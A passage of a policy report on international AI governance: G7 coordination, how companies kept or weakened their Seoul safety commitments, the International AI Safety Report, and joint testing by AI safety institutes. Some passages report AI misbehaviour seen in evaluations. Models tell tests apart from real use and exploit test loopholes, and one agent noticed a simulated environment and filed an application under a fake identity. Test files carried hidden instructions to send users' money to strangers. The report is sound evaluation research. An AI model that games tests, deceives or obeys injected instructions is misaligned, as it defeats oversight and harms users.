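Black Forest Labs and Domyn signed before their own governments, Germany and Italy, had done so. The lack of a matching government commitment matters more for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, because they promised to comply with standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. For American companies, the most important of these authorities is the US government, which made no promise in Paris to set standards and may never do so. European rules or US state laws could fill some of the gap, but otherwise the three companies'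 promise may cover few standards.

### Is the G7 the fastest place to coordinate?

Supporters of the G7 argue that it can coordinate on frontier models faster than other forums because it brings together the government with the most authority over the leading developers and that government's closest allies. In October, ministers similarly stressed the group's "unique role" among like-minded countries. Bitter considers the G7 the main forum for coordination between advanced economies and the most powerful AI companies.

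The G7 brought people together quickly. Within five days of the order, leaders were discussing it with the US president and the head of the company concerned. The Cyber Expert Group already existed and had completed a simulation a month earlier. A new institution would have needed rules, staff and money before its first meeting.

The G7 took much longer to make decisions than the US government, which imposed, eased and withdrew its controls in 18 days. G7 digital ministers published their statement 130 days after the order, and in it they mentioned a high-level group only as a possibility.

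The main objection is that however quickly the allies meet, they still have to wait for Washington. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the order three days later made no exception for British users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on American decisions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach "volatile", which makes it hard for allies to plan around.

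*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had also asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, but had dropped the request by 11 October. If an American developer complied with such a request, British officials could do little testing of its unreleased models, however good their laboratory or their relations within the G7.

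Dependence also gives the allies a reason to value the G7, where they can put their case directly to the US president. It is hard to tell from the events of June whether this works. Lutnick lifted the controls 13 days after Évian, and private pressure from allies may have helped. But he publicly credited a review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also restored access to American organisations first. On the public evidence, Anthropic's negotiations with the Commerce Department mattered more than the summit.

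The G7's speed would be easier to judge if the United States promised to warn allies before cutting off a model and to consider exceptions for hospitals, banks and testing institutes. The G7's published texts on frontier models from June and October contain no such promise. Even with one, the G7 could coordinate only the developers within its members' reach. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the disputed results, which suggests that some of the relevant abilities were already available from China, a country outside the group.

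The United States, whose decisions the allies are trying to influence, will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and will therefore decide whether the high-level group returns to the agenda.

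## Have governments and companies kept the promises they made?

Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks. Twelve had done so by March 2025, and no others had by September 2026. Governments also agreed in Seoul to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk, but they don't appear to have finished that work. The main group that tracks whether the G7 keeps its promises nevertheless gives it high scores, including 91% for the digital promises its leaders made in 2025.

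### What did companies promise at Seoul?

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more signed later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to take four main steps:

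1. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduces it, and explain how it chose them.
2. Test its models against these thresholds before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what it will do if the safeguards fall short, up to abandoning the model.

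The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish all this. They also promised to publicly explain any later changes and their reasons for making them, and agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

But each company sets its own thresholds. It should seek advice from its home government and consider outside evaluations, though only "as appropriate". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises this arrangement because developers define safety, judge whether they meet their own definition and interpret the results. A company could technically keep its promise by choosing a threshold that no model will reach for years.

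### Who published a framework?

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, the list already included all twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had published only a draft, which it replaced that August.

The other eight signatories are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, TII and Z.ai. IBM summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, so METR lists only the remaining six as having published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken the promise.

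Judging by the timing, the deadline probably persuaded some companies to publish their policies, or at least to publish them sooner. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three. Companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and all twelve were on METR's list by March, so at least seven appeared in the first three months of the year, close to the Paris summit.

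The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta and xAI had published something by then but, in the group's judgement, had not kept every part of the promise.

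### What do the frameworks leave out?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the twelve frameworks. Three of the elements it looked for are central to the Seoul promise: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release and conditions for halting development.

| Company | Thresholds | When to halt release | When to halt development |
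|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

By this measure, six of the twenty signatories had published all three elements. Cohere's framework concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The company argued that research on how likely models are to act autonomously was still too immature to rely on. That view of the science is defensible, but Cohere had promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

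METR recorded only whether each element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the companies had committed to. It scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median of all twelve was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

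Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which was one of the main duties in the Seoul text. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable criteria. They tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Almost none described a way to identify unknown kinds of risk.

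The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues chose an ideal that they did not expect AI companies to meet yet. They also judged only the frameworks, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

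### What happened when companies changed their frameworks?

Companies have revised their frameworks several times since Paris, and many of the revisions weakened existing commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if these count as changes, that share falls to just under half.

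The Seoul signatories had promised to be open about such changes. Zhu checked eight revisions for which the company had published some explanation and found that the explanations left out 30% of the important changes. They described another 34% only vaguely, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

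One of Google DeepMind's changes made a threshold harder to test, although the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, and it had included doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version refers to "historical rates" instead.

Zhu's figures should be read with caution because Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, though its results were not flattering. When it revised its framework in February 2026, it explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments but omitted 27 of 86 important changes from that explanation.

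In the most significant retreat from companies' promises, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches their red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is understandable because a company that pauses alone could lose ground to them. The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, but it does allow companies' approaches to "evolve", and companies may be relying on that clause.

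The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades cover much more than the Seoul promises, including military work and harm to users. They also depend partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, even if it has kept its promises.

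xAI's record shows how a company can publish thresholds without being bound by them. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results.

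### The company commitments from New Delhi

Companies made a smaller set of promises at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. They agreed to inform policy on matters such as jobs by producing evidence on how people use AI, and to improve tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said companies would share anonymised and aggregated information, according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

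The New Delhi promises could help people who speak languages that developers rarely test, but they do not require a company to limit any model. Some of the work was also under way before the summit. Anthropic had been publishing statistics on the use of Claude since February 2025, so it could meet much of the first promise by continuing to do so. No independent group appears to have checked these promises as the Midas Project checked those from Seoul, and checking them would be hard without an agreed list of what each company should publish and when.

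### Did governments agree on risk thresholds?

The shared risk thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul do not appear in the later summit declarations or the Paris call, although officials may have exchanged drafts in private. This made the companies' own task harder. They had agreed that their thresholds should be consistent with international agreements their home governments had joined, but they had no common threshold to follow. The definitions that METR collected for biological weapons show how far the companies differed in late 2025:

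- Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
- G42 set its threshold at helping someone with only introductory experience in biology, or at making it easier to design far more damaging weapons.
- OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
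- Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with a world that had no generative AI.

A model that helps science graduates a lot but beginners only a little could cross Anthropic's threshold without crossing the first part of G42's. To agree on one threshold, governments would have to decide whose abilities matter, which weapons to include, what to compare the model with and how much help is too much. The last decision is probably the hardest because none of these companies put a number on it.

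Although there is a case for waiting, governments could have published a provisional definition with a review date, which would have given companies and testing institutes something to criticise. Microsoft's framework defends thresholds in words rather than numbers because the science of measuring these risks is still developing. A bad international threshold could also be difficult to change.

### How does the G7 Research Group score promises?

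The G7 Research Group scores each member on each promise it assesses, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The EU counts as the eighth member. The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

Suppose six members comply fully, one complies partly and one fails. Their scores add up to 5, so the average across the eight members is 0.625, or about 81% on the percentage scale.

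The 81% is an average score, and only six of the eight members, or 75%, fully kept the promise. Five full scores and three partial ones also give 0.625, although in that case nobody failed outright. A promise gets 50% if every member kept it only partly, or if half kept it and half ignored it. Readers therefore need the individual scores as well as the average to know what happened.

*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports average compliance of 74% with G7 promises on AI, quantum computing and other digital subjects, with the United States at 76%. For promises made at the 2025 Kananaskis summit, the average was 91% and the US score was 84%. Kirton, who directs the research group, considers the G7 a "proven performer" in this field.

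The 74% figure covers 22 promises that the G7 Research Group chose to assess, and is slightly below the G7's average of 78% on all subjects. It is hard to reconcile with the group's yearly scores. The lowest was 72%, for 2019, while the scores for 2000, 2023 and 2024 were all between 94% and 100%. Even if 19 of the 22 promises came from 2019 and one came from each of the other three years, the average would be about 75%. The yearly scores may cover a different set of promises, or one of the figures may be wrong.

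Kirton's 91% figure is almost certainly the final score for only six of the 70 digital promises that leaders made at Kananaskis. Leaders made 148 promises there in all, and the group selected 20 to score, including these six on the digital economy. The six had averaged 83% by December 2025. The group chose the 20 to reflect the summit's main subjects and Canada's priorities, so they are not a random sample, and the other 64 digital promises may have fared better or worse.

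*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) also covers a short period, from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. A government can start a training program or hold a workshop in that time, but it may take years to find out whether either helped.

### Why can high scores mislead?

The clearest evidence comes from earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

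The companies did best, at 92%, on labelling AI-generated sound and images. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of these got full marks because they had nothing to label. Every company also earned the point for describing what its models can do, which helps to advertise them. They did much worse on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for this promise as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with its other results. A company could therefore get a respectable total from the easy promises while neglecting a difficult one that matters more for safety.

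Other high scores reflect plans that already existed. For example, a G7 government that promises to train workers in AI may have budgeted for the training before the summit.

Publishing a document also doesn't necessarily reduce a risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give a company a good score for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Promises that require more than a document can be harder to keep. Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary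 safety commitments*.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the commitments at the Seoul summit published frameworks, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did neither. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is the simplest way to judge the summit's effect, but companies that already cared about safety were probably more willing to sign, so the summit may not explain the difference.

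The first seven companies to sign the White House promises scored 69% on average in an assessment by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the assessment. The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because the promises suited its business practices better.

A better comparison would measure both signatories and similar companies that hadn't signed, before and after the summit. If signatories' safety scores rose by 40 points and the other companies' rose by 25, the commitments might explain the 15-point difference. This would still assume that nothing else affected the two groups differently, which is difficult to assume here because there are few frontier developers, most of the largest Western ones signed, and the EU was drafting its own rules for them in the same months.

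Comparing G7 governments with others is just as hard, because many similar countries attend the same summits or belong to the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. Internal records might help more than another set of scores. If a budget or company plan was written before a summit and later revised to cite the promise, that would be fairly strong evidence that the promise made a difference.

### From promises to legal duties

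Some of the Seoul promises are now law for some companies. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and it can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to keep such a framework and give each update to the regulator. Both sets of rules still let companies set the thresholds.

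There is little sign so far that the California law has led companies to promise less, although a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to. Among the revisions with a published explanation, Zhu found that 78% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings before the law took effect, and 72% afterwards. Companies also did not become more open about their changes. Their explanations omitted or only vaguely mentioned 60% of important changes before the law and 67% after it. These figures cover only three revisions before the law and five after it, so neither difference is strong evidence of the law's effect.

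## What shared safety research and testing have the forums produced?

The early summits led to two projects that are still running. One is the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of what scientists know about the most capable AI models. The other is a network of ten government bodies that test such models. Its members have published three joint tests, the last in July 2025. They learned a good deal about how to test AI, but they designed none of the tests to decide whether a model was safe to release.

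### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK chose the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). Two shorter updates followed, the second on 25 November 2025 (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

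More than 30 people, most of them from universities and research organisations, write the report and decide what goes into it. They summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a later draft goes to senior scientists, civil society groups, companies and a panel of experts nominated by governments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the report covers, were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition.

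The panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the EU and the UN. They comment on drafts but do not approve the text. On climate change, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major scientific report line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and makes it harder for one government to weaken a finding, but governments can also more easily ignore findings they never approved.

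The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for handling disagreement, which were written for the first report. The chair tries to reach consensus among the panel and decides if that fails. Panel members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also explain where experts disagree and why. For example, the 2026 edition treats a slowdown, continued growth and a dramatic acceleration in progress up to 2030 as all plausible, without choosing between them.

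The United States has stepped back from the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025, the UK government's list of panel members still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The list in the 2026 edition has no American nominee. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The report did not need US approval, but most of the leading developers are American.

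### What did the 2026 edition find, and did governments use it?

One finding is that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability. Another finding is that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

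Other findings went out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The shorter updates are meant to help with this, though the reasons testing is difficult probably change more slowly than the models' abilities.

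There is more evidence that governments circulate the report than that they act on it. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the Australian government republished the November update on its website. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition praising practical approaches such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the New Delhi declaration, which his government negotiated that month, contains no such thresholds. Officials may well rely on the report in private briefings. A law or decision that a government changed because of the report would be better evidence that governments act on it.

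### How has the network of institutes changed?

The UK and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Leaders at the Seoul summit backed the idea. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China and India are not members. Germany and Italy are the only G7 countries that are not individual members, although the EU's AI Office takes part.

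The two founding institutes then changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and dropped its work on bias to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for national security risks, but it must also promote American innovation and resist foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

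The network dropped "safety" from its name too. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. It also fits the members' work, which had mostly been comparing ways of measuring AI.

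The American role had shrunk by then. The US institute helped lead the first joint test in 2024 but took no part in the third, in July 2025. For one of the cybersecurity tests, the other members still used software that the American center had published.

### One model, three testers

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes two tests that all three ran. One was a set of school maths problems. The other was a reading test that included questions the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Both tests were probably too easy to separate the best models, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a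 test together.

| Institute | Maths score | Method for the reading test | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they allowed the model to write. After they corrected for these differences, the highest and lowest scores were 1.6 points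 apart.

An error of that size could matter a great deal if governments ever agree on risk thresholds. If they had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 93% on some test, Singapore would at first have cleared this model and the other two institutes would not have, although all three were testing the same thing.

The gap in reading scores, by contrast, arose because the institutes deliberately chose different methods. The score gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. The US team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team after spending extra time on its instructions and telling the model to reason first. The British score may be closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get. For dangerous abilities, the determined user's result is usually more important, because an attacker would also work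 on the instructions. However, the institutes varied several things at once, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

In a third test, which only the US institute ran, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Its testers wrote their worked examples in English even when testing other languages, which may have widened the gap. The network's members concluded that they needed native speakers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise on languages, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK.

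### What happened when the institutes tested agents?

The third exercise was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members, all except the United States, tested AI agents equipped with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

For the first part, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Farsi, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model handled about 46% of the tasks correctly on average and the smaller one about 23%. A model also failed if it refused a harmless task, so these figures are not the share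 of harmful requests that the models resisted.

Members then checked the answers by hand and compared their verdicts with those of two other AI models acting as judges. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient. This is a serious problem for governments that hope to test many models cheaply, because people can read only a small share of what an agent does.

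The Canadian team found that a model can look safe because it is incompetent. The models often failed to carry out harmful instructions hidden in Farsi, mainly because they used the translated tools badly. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government that looked only at the scores could wrongly conclude that the models are safe in Farsi.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more models on hacking puzzles. The models solved about 68% and 57% of the easier puzzles and about 11% and 8% of the harder ones. Some attempts failed because of the testers' mistakes. In one puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of similar technical faults appeared in the records of 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the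 models could do.

Even the published account has an error of this kind. Seah and colleagues report in their results that temperature, a setting for randomness, hurt the performance of "Model E" but not "Model F". Their list of key findings swaps the two models, so a tester who relied on it would adjust the wrong one.

### What does joint testing need?

To test a model together, institutes need comparable methods, access to the model, a safe way to share findings, and enough staff and computing power. The network has made the most progress on methods. In July 2026 it completed its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers the choice of tests, the settings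 and scoring rules, how to bring out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep. Several of these caused the disagreements in 2024. Agents, which gave the institutes the most trouble, are a priority for later guidance.

Access to models is much weaker. For the first exercise and the cybersecurity part of the third, the institutes chose models that were already openly released. The network appears to have no right of its own to examine unreleased models. Members that get access do so through separate arrangements with developers, as the British institute did when it helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Companies that signed the Paris call in November promised to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate".

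The members also need a way to share dangerous information. If one institute discovers how to make a model help with a biological weapon, the others should know, but publishing the method would help attackers. Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold details of this kind. The proposal works for publications but does not settle who should receive the withheld details, and the network has not announced a secure channel for all ten members.

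Two countries can settle this more easily. On 13 October 2026, Canada and the UK renewed an AI security partnership announced in May 2024. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), they will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They will also regularly exchange information on new capabilities and risks and work on common security standards. But more than two years after the original agreement, they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. A Five Eyes channel is also of little use to Japan, Kenya or Singapore, which belong to the network but not to the alliance.

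Staff and computing power are unevenly spread among members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, one of the few original contributions by a member that wasn't leading, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method.

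Adan and colleagues conclude that an institute can take part in testing without gaining the ability to test independently. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no computing power of its own. Canada's similar role suggests that national income is not the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted to do more, and dividing the work can make sense when only one side has speakers of the language. But it means Kenya would probably need outside help to repeat the test on a model that Kenyans had started using.

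### Are these the summits' most durable achievement?

The report and the network are among the summits' most lasting results. Both have survived three changes of host and a US government that is sceptical of AI safety, and both have produced work that outsiders can read and criticise. By contrast, the risk thresholds planned at Seoul never appeared in public.

The joint tests and the report both depend heavily on the UK for their survival. The UK coordinates the network and, with Singapore, helped lead all three tests. It also provides the report's secretariat, together with Bengio's institute in Montreal. The UK government (2025) agreed to do this until the report had "a suitable long-term international home", and a year later the British institute's staff were still listed as part of the secretariat. A budget cut in London could therefore damage both projects. The report now also has to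 fit around a newer UN scientific panel, which is partly why the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable models.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, argue that the summits need a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings so that work on frontier models is not neglected as the events grow. Bengio is one of the fourteen people behind this proposal, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the uncertainty about who will host the report supports their argument. The network's joint testing has also slowed. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025, although models improved a great deal in that period.

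The institutes' bigger weakness is that they have little power. They mostly depend on developers for access, and governments can interfere, as the Trump administration briefly did with the British institute this year. Most institutes also cannot stop a release, whatever they find. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it is part of the European Commission, which has been able to restrict general-purpose models under EU law since August 2026. Elsewhere, a minister or a developer would have to act on the institute's warning.

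Better methods may also not be enough. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned British policymakers that the monitoring of AI models is advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*. The network's guidance can help several institutes get the same score for the same model, but they could all get the same misleading score if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use. There were small signs of this in the third joint exercise, where on at least seven occasions in English an agent appeared to notice that its surroundings were simulated. On one of these occasions, the agent created a fake identity, used it to file an application, and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

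## Have the forums brought national rules and technical standards closer together?

Rules for the most capable AI models have become more alike since 2023, but the summits and the G7 contributed only a little to this. The EU, California and New York have all adopted rules that require large developers to keep a safety framework and report serious incidents, although New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. New York's legislators copied much of their law from California's, and both laws mainly require what leading companies were already doing. The forums probably helped indirectly, because the Seoul summit pushed some companies to publish frameworks in the first place.

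### Three ways for rules to fit together

- Identical rules: two governments adopt the same requirements. A company may still have to file twice, and two regulators can read the same words differently.
- Mutual recognition: each government keeps its own rules but accepts a company that has met the other's.
- Interoperability: the rules differ, but a company can use the same evidence under all of them.

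Suppose testing a model costs $2 million and preparing a filing costs $50,000. If three governments each require different tests, the developer pays $6.15 million. If all three accept the same tests but require separate filings, the cost falls to $2.15 million. Full mutual recognition would save only another $100,000, by replacing the three filings with one. When testing is the main expense, the interoperability that leaders asked for in Seoul therefore brings most of the savings without requiring any government to give up its own rules.

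Mutual recognition is harder because each government has to trust the other's regulator. California has a one-way version. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets a state office decide that a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet California's requirement by following the federal rule. New York's law has almost the same clause, but neither state can use it to accept a report written for the EU or for the other state.

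### How experts write a standard

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, comes from two bodies based in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations, which share a committee on AI. A standard usually goes through five steps:

1. A member proposes a project. The others vote on whether to start, and several must promise to supply experts.
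2. The experts, many of them employed by companies, write a draft and revise it after comments from the committee.
3. All national members vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting participants support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. Members hold a final vote, which they can skip if the draft needs no technical changes, and ISO and IEC publish the standard.
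5. National bodies may adopt it, companies may pay an auditor to certify that they follow it, and a government or large customer may require it.

ISO and IEC published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and corrects problems. An auditor checks that these procedures exist and that staff use them, but does not judge whether a particular model is safe, so two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

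### Where do summit and G7 texts enter?

Neither the summits nor the G7 has a vote at ISO or IEC. The seven G7 countries vote separately, and China votes on the same terms. If 30 countries voted on a draft, seven votes against would be 23%, just too few to block it.

The main standards projects also began before the first summit, at Bletchley Park, so the summits had little chance to influence them. ISO/IEC 42001 was published about six weeks after Bletchley, but experts had been drafting it for years. The European Commission requested standards for the EU's AI Act in May 2023, more than five months before the summit.

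Forum texts can still matter if governments act on them at home. A government can ask its national standards body to propose a project, it can pay for experts to take part, or it can refer to the finished standard in a law. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 also asks developers to help write standards. In October 2026, G7 digital ministers wanted to draw on standards bodies including ISO/IEC and the European bodies ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, 春夏冬 reported, but the ministers did not request a new standard.

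One government can shape a technical standard without a summit declaration or the agreement of the G7, as the UK did with AI cybersecurity. In January 2025 it published a code of practice and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI published a technical specification based on the code that April and later turned the specification into a European standard.

### European standards are arriving late

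CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies from across Europe, are writing the standards that support the AI Act. Once they finish one, the European Commission checks it against the law and can list it in the EU's Official Journal. Listing gives the standard a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Regulators then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence otherwise.

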